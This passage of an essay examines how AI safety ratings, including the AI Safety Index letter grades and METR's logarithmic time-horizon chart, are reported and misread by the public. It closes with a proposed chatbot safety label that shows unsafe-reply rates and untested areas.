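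One company's models can also differ in safety. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades individual models on criteria such as respect for human rights and historical accuracy. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an A and Claude Opus 4.6 a B, although they scored 81 and 79. The AI Safety Index gives Anthropic one grade, based on evidence from five months before the company released Claude Fable 5.2.

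### From domain grades to headlines

The index produced headlines that leave different impressions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* initially suggests that one company did well, while eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* suggests that no company did. The grades partly support both impressions, since Anthropic came first with only a C+. The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) mentions no grade. It reports a finding that the grades don't show, which is that four leading companies had weakened promises to pause development.

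The biggest distortion comes from turning a rank into an absolute claim. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. Those experts gave it a C+ for its practices, the best grade of nine companies, but a D+ for Existential Safety. Krishan reports the C+ two paragraphs later, though many people read only the headline and the first lines.

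The "C+" in the headlines also depended on a narrow margin. A B- is worth 2.7 points on the institute's scale, and its published grades appear to be rounded down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. An increase of 0.3 points in one domain, about the difference between a B- and a B, would have raised its overall score to 2.71. The best grade in the headlines would then have been a B-, with almost no change in the company's practices.

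Letter grades can also hide differences. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for Risk Assessment, although OpenAI had the highest score. The institute's report is inconsistent on two grades. Its main table gives OpenAI a C overall and shows D+ as the best result for Existential Safety, but the text elsewhere gives OpenAI a C+ and gives C- as the best result for Existential Safety, which Krishan repeated.

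The institute has a reasonable case for using letter grades. It wants to make companies' practices visible and comparable, so that concern for their reputations offsets the commercial pressure to neglect safety. It also wants to help the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. A ranking alone always puts some company first, but grades based on fixed standards can show that even that company falls short. The eWeek and eNCA headlines suggest that this message got through.

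There is less evidence that the grades change what companies do. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half of them had answered it. But Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and xAI, which had answered an earlier survey, did not answer this one.

A low grade can also have more than one cause. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. Axios notes that several of the experts are prominent critics of how companies are developing advanced AI. Their judgments may still be right, but readers can't check them from a letter grade.

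### METR's chart of time horizons

Some of the public learns about AI risk from a chart of capability. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The chart plots each model's horizon against its release date.

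A "time horizon" of five hours means that a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The name is easy to misread, because the model doesn't necessarily work alone for that long and can't be relied on for such tasks. It may finish them in minutes. In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but for an 80 percent success rate, the task length fell to 27 minutes.

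METR's chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples instead of equal amounts. The next table compares two 27-centimetre-tall charts, a linear one that starts at zero and a logarithmic one that starts at one minute.

| Time horizon | Height on a linear chart | Height on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.07 cm | 5.1 cm |
| 1 hour | 1.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
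| 13.5 hours | 13.5 cm | 24.5 cm |
| 27 hours | 27.0 cm | 27.0 cm |

On the logarithmic chart, the rise from 4 minutes to 1 hour takes up almost four times as much space as the rise from 13.5 to 27 hours, even though it adds less than 1 hour rather than 13.5. The linear chart shows the hours correctly but makes the early models almost invisible.

A constant rate of growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, but someone used to linear charts could mistake the straight line for steady, moderate progress.

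The scale also changes how uncertainty looks. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On a linear chart, the part of the error bar above the estimate would be about five times as long as the part below. On a logarithmic chart it is about one and a half times as long, so a reader could easily miss that the upper limit is more than 15 hours above the estimate. METR said it had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit, so the width of the interval partly reflects the test.

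Experiments confirm that many people misread logarithmic graphs. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed Americans a graph of deaths over time on either a logarithmic or a linear scale. About 41 percent of those who saw the logarithmic graph correctly identified in which of two weeks deaths had risen more, compared with 84 percent of those who saw the linear one. The question was about amounts, which favours a linear scale. A question about growth rates might have given a different result.

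Scientists also misread logarithmic graphs. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (2018), Menge and colleagues report that, by their overall measure, 93 percent of the ecologists they surveyed interpreted linear graphs correctly, but only 56 percent did when both axes were logarithmic. METR's chart has only one logarithmic axis, so it may be easier to read.

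People who misread a graph may still support the same policies. Romano and colleagues found that the scale affected policy preferences, but a Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues (2020) found no effect on support for confinement during the pandemic. Nobody appears to have tested this with METR's chart. A newspaper that reprints the chart could show both scales side by side, print the hours next to a few models and explain in the caption that each model fails half of the tasks at its horizon.

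### A format for the public

The label below is for an invented chatbot. It belongs where people choose a product, such as an app store or sign-up page, because the experiment on warnings suggests that a banner shown during the conversation comes too late.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | An independent laboratory sent 2,000 messages that mentioned self-harm to the October 2026 version |
| Result | About 10 unsafe replies per 1,000 (likely range 6 to 15) |
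| Comparison | Five other chatbots in the same test: 4 to 40 per 1,000 |
| Not tested | Long conversations; languages other than English |
| Details | Link to the results for every hazard, with examples |

The result and the comparison are frequencies with the same denominator, which helps people judge whether 10 unsafe replies per 1,000 is good or bad. An outside body should choose which hazard appears on the label, because the developer could pick the one on which its model did best.

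Developers are most likely to leave out the "Not tested" row. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers of 30 prominent AI agents disclosed much more about capabilities than about safety. The trial of Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard suggested that readers may not notice such gaps without help. As with the formats for officials, no experiment has tested whether this label helps people choose.

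A letter grade is justified when people have to choose quickly and mostly want the same thing, as they do with nutrition and restaurant hygiene labels. It should apply to one version of one model and to a single hazard, or to several hazards with a minimum requirement for each. The publisher should set the grade boundaries before testing and print the rate beside the letter. A grade for a company's practices can be useful to journalists, investors and voters if its title makes clear that it rates the company.

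The evidence must also be precise enough to support the letter grade. Suppose a B covers 5 to 20 unsafe replies per 1,000. The chatbot above gets a B because its whole range, 6 to 15, is inside that band. If the laboratory had sent only 200 messages and found 2 unsafe replies, the rate would be the same, but the range would be 3 to 36. The label should then show "not enough tests" instead of a letter.
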